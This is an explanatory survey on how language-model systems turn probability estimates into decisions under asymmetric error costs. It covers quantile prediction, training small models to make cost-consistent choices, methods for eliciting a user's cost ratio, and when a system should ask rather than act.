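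Repeated sampling also requires more computation for each answer, a drawback that *RELISH* (2026) points out. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) avoided most of this extra computation by training a small add-on network to estimate seven quantiles of a model's answers from its internal activity, before it had generated any digits. On artificial time series, the estimated spread closely followed the spread of 100 sampled answers from Llama-2-7B, an old model. Accuracy fell somewhat on unfamiliar kinds of data. Because the add-on is trained to predict the model's answers rather than actual outcomes, it reproduces any overconfidence in those answers.

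### Training a model to produce quantiles

A readout can't make up for a poor distribution. *TRACT* (2025) explains that a model trained to predict numbers as text can make large errors even with the right readout, because its training didn't penalize predictions more for being further from the truth. Several groups have therefore trained models to produce better distributions.

Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, replaced the text output of Mistral-7B with 200 numerical outputs, one for each quantile. They trained these outputs together on pinball loss, using descriptions and prices of Amazon products, used cars and boats. When costs change, a retailer can therefore switch to another quantile without retraining the model.

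Predicting the whole distribution also improved the central estimate. For Amazon products, the median was off by 17 percent on average, compared with 21 percent for a version trained on squared error. For used cars, the errors were 6 and 10 percent. The share of prices below each predicted quantile differed from the intended share by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, which matters for a user who needs an extreme quantile.

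A simpler method, which used the prices of similar products as the forecast, was better calibrated on Amazon products, with an average gap of 1 point, but its 95 percent ranges were more than six times as wide. Even a well-calibrated forecast is of little use to a seller if its range covers almost any price.

The method needs many past cases. Its error on Amazon products was about 40 percent with 1,000 training examples and 24 percent with 100,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given 512 examples in its prompt and no extra training, had an error of 38.5 percent.

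Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, gave the model similar past cases along with each description and let each of 99 quantiles draw on different parts of the text. For the smallest model they tested on Airbnb listings, the second change made the 90 percent ranges about a quarter as wide. The overall score for distribution quality improved only slightly, from 0.459 to 0.468, and it fell slightly for a larger model. Narrower ranges are better only if they still contain the outcome about 90 percent of the time.

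Zhu and colleagues also show how the wrong training data can remove the tails. Suppose a shop has daily sales figures but trains a model on each product's median daily sales. The model will learn how much the medians vary between similar products, not how much sales vary from day to day, so its 0.95 quantile will be far too low for setting daily stock, even though the shop used pinball loss.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can remove spread in another way. If the reward for each sampled prediction depends on its squared error, the model learns to avoid variation even when the outcome is uncertain. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead score a whole set of predictions with

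average distance from the outcome − half the average distance between predictions.

Lower scores are better, so each prediction's reward is how much it lowers the set's score. If the outcome is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8, squared error ranks 8 last. Under the new reward, 8 earns as much as 4 and about three times as much as 3, because it is the only prediction above the outcome. Models trained this way were better calibrated, and their average predictions also improved. In a test of predicting how fast pieces of code would run, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.60 with the squared-error reward to 0.66 with the new one.

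### How small models handle stated costs

These methods produce better distributions, but someone still has to choose the quantile. Yamin and colleagues, who supplied the example of the student at risk of dropping out, studied whether small models can learn to do the whole calculation. The intended users were organisations that must keep data on their own computers or can't afford a large model.

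They built 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. Each case came with five pairs of costs, ranging from a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss to a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gave thresholds from 91 down to 9 percent. They presented every combination in eight ways, two for each of the four kinds in the next table. The four examples all have a threshold of 9 percent, which the prompts never stated.

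| Kind of description | Acting | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Pay a premium of 100 | Risk a loss of 1,100 |
| Bet | Stake 100 to win 1,000 | Decline |
| Payment | Receive 1,100 only if the event occurs | Receive 100 for certain |
| Ratio | A false alarm costs 1 | A miss costs 10 |

The researchers tested three versions each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. As with the student, they first obtained an average probability without mentioning costs, then asked for a decision and a new probability in a fresh conversation.

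When the models had to answer immediately, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply, and larger models did little better. The probabilities also shifted by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points once the models saw the costs, even after allowing for random variation between replies. A decision can match the probability in its reply even when that probability has shifted. For example, a model that first puts the student's risk at 5 percent and then, after seeing the costs, at 25 percent will offer support. That decision fits the new probability but not the original one, though nothing about the student has changed.

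Some of these apparent errors may have reasonable explanations. In six of the eight descriptions, the prompt for immediate answers did not tell the model to minimise expected cost. A cautious person might buy insurance when the risk is slightly below the threshold, which the test would count as a mistake. A bookmaker's odds or an insurer's premium can also be evidence about how likely an event is, so changing a belief after seeing them can be rational. Neither explanation applies to the ratio descriptions, which stated the goal and gave only relative costs or rewards.

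The three strongest models, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models, contradicted themselves much less often when they could reason first, in 5 to 8 percent of decisions. The smaller models still did so in 15 to 50 percent, even with worked examples in the prompt.

### Training models on their own beliefs

The researchers trained each model on example replies that gave the model's own average probability and the action with the lowest expected cost at that probability. They never used the actual outcomes. Some examples contained only the final answer. Others also contained reasoning, with one of the model's own explanations of the risk followed by a worked calculation of the costs.

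They kept five of the 20 subjects out of training completely. They also trained eight versions of each model in each style, leaving out a different pair of descriptions each time. In four versions, the pair made up a whole kind, such as both descriptions of bets. In the other four, a similar description stayed in training.

Training on immediate answers reduced contradictions for every model. The improvement carried over to new subjects, where error rates were at most 3 percentage points higher, but the models still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 percent of decisions when the descriptions were of a kind left out of training.

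Training with reasoning did better on familiar descriptions, where the three strongest models erred less than 2 percent of the time. But on kinds of description left out of training, three of the six models did worse than they had when asked to reason without training. They had probably learned the calculations for particular kinds of payoff better than the general principle.

Beliefs showed the reverse pattern. Training on immediate answers reduced the shift in the stated probability to between 2 and 12 percentage points. New descriptions added at most 2 points to that shift, but new subjects doubled or tripled it. A developer could therefore miss a trained model's difficulty with new kinds of payoff by testing only new subjects, or its unstable beliefs by testing only new payoffs.

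Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models' stated probabilities and decisions, separately and together, on problems with a known correct probability. Rewarding accurate probabilities made them more accurate but did not always improve the decisions. Rewarding good decisions improved only the decisions, so the models may have learned a shortcut. Training the two together improved both, but the gains depended on asking for answers in the same format as in training.

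### Recognising that a cost is missing

A model that has learned to always make a decision will do so even when it lacks the information it needs. To test for this, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half the problems with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the student example, "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out" replaced the cost of unnecessary support. The right response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

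Without training, models giving immediate answers correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11 to 43 percent of problems. Always replying that the information was complete would have been right half the time. After training, the smallest Gemma model was right 85 percent of the time and the others at least 93 percent.

The training may have made it too easy to tell stated costs from irrelevant sentences. Every cost was stated by saying that one option "leaves you" a certain amount "worse off" than the other, and the irrelevant sentences never used those words. A model could learn to look for the phrase without understanding what a decision requires. If a college writes "we can't spare many tutors," it is indicating that unnecessary support has a cost, but the experiment doesn't show how a trained model would treat that sentence.

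Training the models to spot missing costs made them worse at decisions. On problems that stated both costs, the models trained to answer immediately chose an action that contradicted their stated probability 12 to 27 percent of the time. The researchers therefore combined two trained models. The first checks whether both costs are present, and if one is missing, it reports the probability and stops. Otherwise it passes the problem to the second model, which was trained only on complete problems and reasons before deciding.

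The second model made errors on 2 to 18 percent of the problems it received. Overall, the pair handled 88 to 99 percent of problems correctly for five of the six models. A single model trained to do both jobs handled 78 to 94 percent correctly across all six. But if the first model doesn't detect a missing cost, the second cannot send the problem back.

### Coherent decisions can still be wrong

A model's decisions are coherent if they follow from its own beliefs and the stated costs. Suppose a model puts a student's chance of dropping out at 4 percent, when 60 percent of similar students drop out. If the costs justify offering support above a threshold of 9 percent, withholding it is coherent but wrong. Training examples built from the model's own probability teach it to repeat the 4 percent estimate. Before training, the same model might have inconsistently raised its estimate to 20 percent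 on seeing the costs and, by luck, made the right decision to offer support. In that case, training would have made the model more consistent but its decision worse.

A developer with records of past students could reduce this risk by using them to correct the probabilities in the training examples. Sun and colleagues' rewards for accurate beliefs serve the same purpose, but they require knowing the correct probability, which is rarely possible outside artificial problems.

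Coherence doesn't make the costs right either. If someone at the college enters 1,000 instead of 100 as the cost of unnecessary support, the threshold rises from 9 to 50 percent. A perfectly coherent model will then stop helping students with a 40 percent risk, though a less coherent one might still have helped some of them.

### What each remedy needs

The remedies differ in what the user must supply and in how easily they adapt to new costs.

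| Remedy | What it needs | What to do when costs change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program calculates the action | Numerical costs, a list of actions, and probabilities or samples | Run the program again | Ignores anything the reported belief leaves out |
| A readout suited to the loss | Many sampled answers or access to the model's output probabilities | Read out another quantile | Depends on the model's existing spread, which is often too narrow |
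| Training to produce quantiles | Thousands of past cases with known outcomes | Use another quantile | May be unreliable for new kinds of case |
| Training to make decisions | Example decisions and a model the user can retrain | State the new costs in the prompt | Unfamiliar descriptions of the costs |

For a shop that places the same kind of order every day, a program using well-calibrated quantiles is hard to improve on, because the costs are already numbers and the program applies them without error. Training a model to decide makes more sense when the costs are described in varied language, as they would be for an assistant that handles both loans and machine repairs.

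Even then, the model does not have to do the arithmetic. It could extract the two costs from the text and report a probability, which a program could compare with the threshold. This would prevent calculation errors, but the model could still misread the costs. If it swapped the cost of a miss with the cost of a false alarm, for example, the program would apply a threshold of 91 percent instead of 9 percent.

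## How can a system find out what errors cost its user?

Somebody has to supply the error costs that set a system's decision threshold, and few users have them written down. The system can ask for them in several ways or try to infer them from the user's past decisions. The table shows four methods for a clinic deciding which patients to call in for a scan. All the example answers fit a user who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

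| Method | What the system asks | Example answer | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | How much worse off are you if we miss a sick patient? And if we call in a healthy one? | $2,000 and $200 | 10 |
| Stated threshold | At what chance of disease would you call a patient in? | 9% | About 10 |
| Two records of errors | For every 1,000 patients, would you prefer 4 misses and 120 false alarms, or 9 misses and 80 false alarms? | 4 misses and 120 false alarms | At least 8 |
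| Past decisions | Nothing, because it uses the clinic's files | Called in a patient at 10% risk, but not one at 8% | 9 to 11.5 |

### Money or hours lost per error

Asking the user for the costs directly works best when the losses are already in money. As in Elkan's analysis, the system should ask how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one. If treatment costs $200 and an untreated illness leads to $2,200 of later care, failing to treat a sick patient costs $2,000 more than treating them. Treating a healthy patient wastes $200, so the cost ratio is 10 instead of 11.

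Both costs must be in the same unit. A fraud team may think of false alarms in hours and missed fraud in dollars. If a false alarm takes two hours of an investigator's time at $40 an hour, and a missed fraud loses $2,000, then a missed fraud costs 25 times as much as a false alarm.

Unclear time periods cause similar trouble. Suppose goods last one day, and a manager says that holding a unit costs $5 and running short by one costs $15. If the $5 is a daily cost, the critical fractile is 0.75. If it is a weekly cost, the daily cost is about 70 cents and the fractile is 0.95.

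Many people know which error is worse but not by how much. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people about errors in cancer diagnosis for *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. All ten could say which kind was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

### Drawing the costs out in conversation

In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang describe a system for shop managers who have no training in inventory models. A language model, GPT-5-mini, questions the manager and fills in a table with 12 entries, including the holding cost, the shortage cost and the delivery time. In one completed table, holding a unit costs $5 a day and each unit short costs $15. After every reply, the model updates the table, checks for contradictions and asks about any missing entries. A program then calculates when to order and how much, and another language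 model explains the result.

People describe costs loosely, so it is useful to look for contradictions in what they say. One manager said that customers leave when a product is out of stock, but gave a penalty of $2.80 per unit per day. A daily penalty makes sense only if customers wait for the product, so the model responded with a question about whether the manager meant a single loss or a daily one. In another published conversation, a seller of phone chargers made the same contradictory statement and got no such question from the model.

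The model also asked this seller to rate their attitude to risk from −10 (very risk-averse) to 10 (very risk-seeking). The seller answered 3 and explained that this reflected caution, although 3 is on the risk-seeking side. The system multiplies the variability of costs by exp(−rating), so a rating of 3 gives variability a weight of 0.05, while −3 gives it a weight of 20. Getting the sign wrong here therefore changes the weight 400-fold. Users are less likely to misunderstand a question about dollars than one about an arbitrary scale.

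Duan, Hu and Jiang simulated the managers with a language model they had trained on 1,184 replies from 66 people playing a store manager. In each of 70 invented scenarios, they gave this model the true costs, which it described informally. The system's ordering policies cost 32.1 percent less on average than those GPT-4o proposed on its own after questioning the same simulated manager. The system did better in 68 of the 70 scenarios.

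The researchers then gave GPT-4o the true figures, and its policies did not improve (p = 0.66). In one scenario, it stopped telling a shop with room for only 80 units to reorder whenever stock fell to 89, but its new policy was still a rough guess. Knowing the costs was not enough for GPT-4o because it could not use them well. Duan, Hu and Jiang treat this as a lasting limit of language models, but one old model is too little evidence for that conclusion.

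The experiment is less informative about how well a conversation uncovers costs. The researchers did not report what the program would have achieved with the true figures, so the results don't show how much money was lost through misunderstandings. The simulated manager also always knew the answers. A real manager may not know what a lost sale costs, and asking for clarification will not help.

### "At what chance would you act?"

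A user who cannot quantify the harm of each error may still be able to name a threshold, the probability at which they would act. Doctors have used this idea since the 1970s, and *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

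*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 version has two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. A system that asks "at what chance would you act?" therefore has to say whether "act" means test or treat.

As before, a threshold *p* corresponds to a cost ratio of (1 − *p*)/*p*.

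| Threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 45% | 1.2 |
| 41% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

An answer of 1 percent implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, while an answer of 5 percent implies that it is 19 times as bad, though the person answering may think the difference is trivial. A change from 41 to 45 percent hardly affects the ratio.

The consequences differ in the same way. If the right threshold is *t*, failing to act on a case with a higher probability *p* has an expected loss equal to *p*/*t* − 1 false alarms. Suppose the right threshold is 1 percent and the system uses 5 percent. If it fails to act on a patient with a 3 percent risk, the expected loss is two false alarms. If the right threshold is 41 percent and the system uses 45 percent, the expected loss for a patient with a 43 percent risk is only about a twentieth of a false alarm.

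Stated thresholds are not very dependable. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that doctors' intuitive thresholds differ from the ones at which they treat, and that doctors often misjudge their patients' risk. A mismatch doesn't show which threshold is wrong, because a doctor may have misreported their priorities or may fail to follow them when busy.

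One way to check a user's threshold for acting is to ask the user for an intuitive one and also calculate one from the weights they give to the consequences. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* found only five studies that had estimated clinicians' thresholds for treating tuberculosis, and most of them used both methods.

### A short search

A system can estimate the user's cost ratio by asking whether they would act in one specific case at a time, narrowing the range with each answer. It should move between cases by multiplying or dividing the odds rather than adding or subtracting percentage points. The odds against the event at the user's threshold for acting equal the cost ratio, so changing the odds by a constant factor gives the same relative precision whether the ratio is large or small.

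Suppose the system assumes that the clinic's ratio is between 1 and 100, and the true ratio is 20. Each question uses the geometric mean of the range's two ends, which is the square root of their product.

| Would you accept this many false alarms to prevent one miss? | Equivalent risk for one patient | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Yes | 10 to 100 |
| 32 | 3.1% | No | 10 to 32 |
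| 18 | 5.3% | Yes | 18 to 32 |
| 24 | 4.0% | No | 18 to 24 |

The system could also ask whether the clinic would call in a patient with a 9.1 percent risk, then one with a 3.1 percent risk, and so on. After four answers, the highest cost ratio consistent with them is only a third higher than the lowest, whatever the true ratio is.

A search that halves the range of probabilities lacks this property. The next table compares the two searches after four questions. The probability search starts with thresholds from 1 to 50 percent, which cover almost the same cost ratios as the other search.

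| True cost ratio | Range left after halving probabilities | Range left after stepping through odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.45 to 1.65 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 13 to 24 | 18 to 24 |
| 60 | 24 to 99 | 56 to 75 |

The probability search is very precise for users who consider the two errors almost equally bad, but it provides little information about those who care most about misses, for whom the choice of threshold matters most.

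### Choosing between two records of errors

Real decisions apply to many people at once, so a user may find it more natural to judge a system's whole record. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the user's preferred trade-off between errors based on such judgments. In the clinic's example, the record with 4 misses has 5 fewer than the other but 40 more false alarms. A user who prefers that record thinks preventing a miss is worth at least eight false alarms.

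The system produces the records by applying different thresholds to the same set of probabilities, then looks for the record the user likes best. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so doubling the precision adds a fixed number of questions. No method based on comparing records can improve on that rate.

In the first practical test, Ali and colleagues asked participants to compare pairs of cancer-detection systems using diagrams of the results for 100 patients. The search took four comparisons to halve the range of possible thresholds, because a user's satisfaction rises and then falls as the threshold moves, and a single comparison doesn't locate the peak. The search stopped once the range was less than 5 percentage points wide.

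The resulting thresholds ran from 3.1 to 35.9 percent, which correspond to cost ratios of 31 and 1.8. Six of the ten participants had ratios between 6 and 7. The researchers then showed everyone 15 random pairs. For nine of the ten, the estimated ratio predicted more than 85 percent of the choices. The study had no baseline, as the researchers acknowledge, so assuming a ratio of 7 for everyone might have predicted the choices almost as well.

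The search moved in steps of probability, which left the cost ratio imprecise when the probability was low. For the two participants at 3.1 percent, the final range was about 1.6 to 4.7 percent, so the cost ratio could have been anywhere from 20 to 63. For the participant at 35.9 percent, the ratio was between 1.7 and 1.9.

The participants agreed that comparing records was easier than naming a ratio. They also said it would have helped to see the share of cancers each system caught and a description of what the errors would mean for patients. People may consider some misses worse than others, which a bare count doesn't show. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation: Not all misses are alike* (2025) used three experiments with invented detection results to examine whether people's judgments of a system that overlooks a person depend on how dangerous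 the situation is and how hard the person is to detect. If a clinic considers a missed tumour worse in a child than in a 90-year-old, it needs at least two cost ratios.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

A system may be able to estimate the ratio without asking any questions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse what an observer can learn from a series of yes-or-no decisions. One of their examples is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Each decision puts a limit on the doctor's cost ratio, as in these invented cases:

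| Chance of a heart attack | Decision | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Treat | At least 0.05 |
| 8% | Treat | At least 11.5 |
| 5% | Don't treat | At most 19 |
| 0.1% | Don't treat | At most 999 |

Almost any doctor would treat a patient who has a 95 percent chance of being ill and hold back at 0.1 percent, so those decisions reveal very little. Treating at 8 percent and holding back at 5 percent reveals more, because it implies that the doctor considers a missed illness between 11.5 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell make the same point with quarantine. Nobody would confine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, whatever they think about freedom and public health. People disagree about a traveller who has some symptoms and no test result, and their choices reveal how they weigh the two. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the right decision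 is always obvious, no number of observations can identify the cost ratio.

They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To locate the threshold to within ε with probability 1 − δ, an observer needs

number of decisions = ln(2/δ) / (*d* × ε),

where *d* is the density of cases near the threshold. The reasoning is that the observer must see at least one case just above the threshold and one just below it. Suppose 2 percent of patients fall within each percentage point of risk near the threshold, so that *d* is 2. Then 185 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within one percentage point with 95 percent probability. If only 0.2 percent of patients do, it takes 1,845. Even then, a threshold of 5 percent, give or take one point, leaves a cost ratio of anywhere from 16 to 24.

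The other methods also depend on uncertain cases. If a detection system is almost always certain and right, changing its threshold hardly changes its results, so the user has almost nothing to choose between.

### When past choices were mistakes

Yamin and colleagues point out that the same choice, whether by a person or a language model, can reflect different costs if the beliefs behind it differ. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the correct probabilities, which is rarely true. If doctors misjudge their patients' risk, an observer who uses the correct probabilities will mistake some of those misjudgments for unusual priorities.

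Some errors are easier to allow for, such as those of a hurried doctor who may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, it can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements alone and find the threshold as before, with no more decisions than it would need for a perfect doctor. If it doesn't know which information the doctor used, it may still find the threshold under some further conditions, but the number of decisions it needs grows with the square of the precision required.

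These results apply to people who overlook evidence but otherwise choose well, not to people who misapply the costs. Schweitzer and Cachon's participants misapplied them by ordering too close to mean demand. Their average orders imply a cost ratio of 1.4 for the cheap product, where the true ratio was 3, and 0.8 for the expensive one, where it was one third. A system that inferred costs from those orders would treat the mistake as a preference and repeat it.

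A safer approach is for the system to ask the user about the cost ratio implied by past decisions. It can tell the clinic that its files imply a ratio of about 10 and ask whether the clinic intends that. The clinic can then reject the ratio if it came from habit rather than a deliberate choice.

### Letting a language model guess the answer

Some systems save the user time by asking a language model what a similar person would want. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, had a model estimate trade-offs in familiar units, such as how much a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. A program then used the estimates to predict people's choices in seven existing datasets, covering subjects such as transport, cars and credit cards. It updated the estimates as it received more data on each person's choices.

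Before any choices were observed, predictions based on the model's guesses were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those of a system that started with no information. The researchers also compared the guesses with a statistical model fitted to surveys of various sizes. The guesses did as well as a model fitted to a survey of about 6 to 40 people when scored on the quality of their probabilities. When scored on the share of choices predicted correctly, they matched a survey of at most about six people in all but one dataset.

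Most of the value came from the model's knowledge of the task. Telling it a person's age, income and other details added little in most datasets. In three datasets, the uninformed system caught up in accuracy after a single real choice. The model was also far too sure of its guesses, so the researchers had to widen its stated ranges about 16-fold in the development dataset. The work did not study the costs of errors, but its results suggest treating a model's guess as a rough starting range for a search.

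A model's guess about a user's preferences may also depend on how the system asks for it. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, flat or hotel. Each model estimated the most the person would pay for each option and, separately, the price change that would make two offers equally attractive. The two kinds of answer should agree, but they differed significantly in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, and favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13 percent. The study had no human participants, so it can't show which answer was closer to what a person would want, or whether people would be more consistent.

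Interviewing real people can give a system information it would otherwise lack. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), a language model interviewed 30 people about their taste in images, and a program used the interviews to predict their ratings. Without the interview data, the program was no better than a conventional image-rating model. Taste in images is very different from the cost of a missed diagnosis, though, and there is little direct evidence on how well a language model can elicit error costs from real users.

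### Unstable answers and framing

People do not always give the same answer twice. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), American adults chose between pairs of values for AI systems, such as safety and honesty, and saw each pair twice with the order reversed. The 1,649 people in the final sample made the same choice about 79 percent of the time. They took nine seconds longer on pairs where they contradicted themselves, which suggests they were close to indifferent.

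The last few questions in a search for a cost ratio are deliberately close to the user's point of indifference, so some inconsistency in the answers is normal and does little harm. An early mistake is more serious. If the clinic had answered "no" to the question about ten false alarms, the search would have ended with a range of 7.5 to 10 and would never have returned to 20. A system can check for such mistakes by ending with a question from just outside the range, such as whether the clinic would accept 15 false alarms to prevent a miss. If the clinic says "yes", at least one of its answers was wrong.

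Long questionnaires are a poor solution because people give up. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), participants who quit did so after 8.3 questions on average. Ali and colleagues' search took up to 20 comparisons, in sessions held by video call.

The wording of a question can affect the answer too. People may respond differently to a system that "misses 4 percent of cancers" than to one that "catches 96 percent", even though the two descriptions are equivalent. Laidlaw and Russell also warn that people may judge a comparison differently in the abstract than they would after living with the results, which they see as a reason to study real decisions instead.

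Asking the user to compare the errors in two ways can reveal inconsistent answers. Suppose a clinic says that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but would call patients in only when their risk is above 30 percent. That threshold implies that a miss is only 2.3 times as bad. Averaging the two ratios would hide the contradiction. The system should instead show the clinic how many misses and false alarms each ratio would produce among 1,000 of its own patients, and let it choose again.

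### People who bear the cost but are not asked

The person answering the questions often does not bear the full consequences of both errors, so even accurate answers can lead to the wrong threshold for everyone affected. Suppose a bank loses $100 when it misses a fraud and $5 in staff time when it blocks a legitimate payment. Counting only its own losses, the bank should block payments with more than about a 5 percent chance of fraud. But a blocked payment may also leave a customer stranded at a petrol station. If avoiding that is worth $45 to the customer, a false alarm costs the two of them $50 and the threshold that minimizes their combined losses rises to about 33 percent.

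Past decisions can be biased against some groups of people. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating the cost ratio separately for each group, such as emergency patients with and without insurance. If a doctor requires a higher risk of heart attack before treating uninsured patients than insured ones, the doctor is in effect counting a missed heart attack as less serious in uninsured patients. Learning a single ratio from all the decisions would hide this bias, while a system that learned a ratio for each group would copy it. Laidlaw and Russell warn that learning from human decisions can reproduce racism and sexism.

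Asking everyone affected creates another problem, because the system has to combine their answers, and how it averages them affects whose priorities count for more. Suppose one patient representative would call patients in for a scan at a risk of 1 percent and another at 5 percent. Averaging the thresholds gives 3 percent, or a cost ratio of 32. Averaging the corresponding cost ratios, 99 and 19, gives 59, or a threshold of 1.7 percent. The geometric mean of the ratios is 43, or a threshold of 2.3 percent. A patient with a 2 percent risk would get a scan only under the second rule.

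## When should a system ask about costs, and what should it do without an answer?

Every method of learning a user's cost ratio takes some of the user's time. A question is worth that time only if the answer could change what the system does and the benefit of that change would outweigh the interruption.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a clinic's system puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 20 percent. A false alarm costs 1, and a miss is equally likely to cost 1 or 9. Acting has an expected cost of 0.8. Holding back has an expected cost of 0.2 if a miss costs 1 and 1.8 if it costs 9. The average is 1.0, so without more information the system should act.

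If the system learned that a miss costs 1, it would hold back, at an expected cost of 0.2. If it learned that a miss costs 9, it would act, at an expected cost of 0.8. On average, knowing the answer lowers the expected cost from 0.8 to 0.5, so the answer is worth 0.3. If a false alarm wastes an hour of staff time, the answer is worth up to 18 minutes of questioning.

| Chance of disease | Act | Hold back | Know the answer first | Value of the answer |
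|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0 |
| 12% | 0.88 | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 20% | **0.80** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 40% | **0.60** | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 60% | **0.40** | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0 |

The two possible cost ratios give decision thresholds of 10 and 50 percent, so asking which ratio is right helps only when the system's probability falls between them. At 60 percent, the system should act whether a miss costs 1 or 9, so it has no reason to ask, however unsure it is about the costs.

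*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that a question is not worth its burden if the answer would not change the system's beliefs, the value of its later actions, or its permission to act.

Needing permission is a separate reason to ask. A system may be certain that a user wants to make a payment and still need the user's approval.

The value of asking also depends on how often the system can use the answer. One answer would save a clinic with 500 patients at a 20 percent risk the equivalent of 150 false alarms. But if only 60 percent of questions get a usable reply, the value for one patient falls from 0.3 to 0.18 false alarms.

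### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut used the text of an email to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if the estimate was above an upper threshold, did nothing if it was below a lower one, and asked the user if it was in between. This is like deferring to a reviewer, except that the user is the reviewer.

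The thresholds could change with the user's situation. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted calendar is more annoying then, and lower when the user is in a hurry and loses more without help. LookOut's users could also change the assumed utilities or set the two thresholds themselves.

A system can also learn by acting and letting the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares this option with asking first. Suppose an assistant is 80 percent sure which of two meeting times the user means. A question costs 1 unit of annoyance, and undoing a wrong calendar entry costs 3. Acting at once has an expected cost of 0.6, which is less than the cost of asking, so the assistant should act. If it would also send invitations to forty people, and undoing the mistake would cost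 30, the expected cost of acting is 6 and it should ask.

### Why averaging needs a common scale

The clinic example fixed the cost of a false alarm at 1 and let the cost of a miss vary. It seems just as reasonable to fix the cost of a miss at 1. With the same two cost ratios, 1 and 9, a false alarm then costs either 1 or one ninth. At a 20 percent risk, acting has an expected cost of 0.44 and holding back has an expected cost of 0.2. The best uninformed action changes from acting to holding back, even though the patient and the possible ratios are the same.

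| What stays fixed | Threshold without an answer | Best action at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm costs 1 | 17% | Act |
| A miss costs 1 | 36% | Hold back |
| The two costs add up to 1 | 30% | Hold back |

The first scale gives more weight to the possibility that the ratio is 9, because the large cost occurs in that case, while the second gives more weight to the possibility that it is 1.

Sometimes the facts determine which scale is right. If a needless scan costs $200 and the clinic is unsure whether a late diagnosis costs $200 or $1,800, the first row is right. If a late diagnosis certainly costs $1,800 and the clinic is unsure whether a needless scan costs $200 or $1,800, the second row is right. The ratio of late-diagnosis cost to scan cost could be 1:1 or 9:1 in both cases, so the ratio alone doesn't show which cost is uncertain.

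When the uncertainty is about what a person values, there may be no fact that settles which error is worse. Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* considers a choice between sparing one human or two elephants from pain, where an elephant's pain is equally likely to count as much as a human's or only a quarter as much. In units of human pain, helping the elephants is worth 1.25 times as much on average as helping the human, but in units of elephant pain, helping the human is worth 1.25 times as much as helping the elephants. The essay argues that any average across different values depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, and it favors treating the competing views as if they were bargaining over resources.

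A reply, *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues for fixing the value of human welfare, because people understand the value of welfare from their own experience. A clinic could similarly fix the cost of a needless scan, if its patients know what one is like. That choice is defensible but not the only one, and it affects which patients the clinic calls in.

The problem can be hard to spot in software. Boutilier (2003) warned that when a system averages over possible utility functions, its decisions can change with how the designer represents each function. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) assigns 1 to every patient's best possible outcome and 0 to the worst. In the clinic example, that amounts to fixing the cost of a miss, so the system would hold back at 20 percent.

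### The break-even question

The choice of scale changes how much an answer is worth, but on all three scales the answer can change the action only when the probability is between 10 and 50 percent. The system can therefore avoid the averaging problem by asking which action is better given the user's costs.

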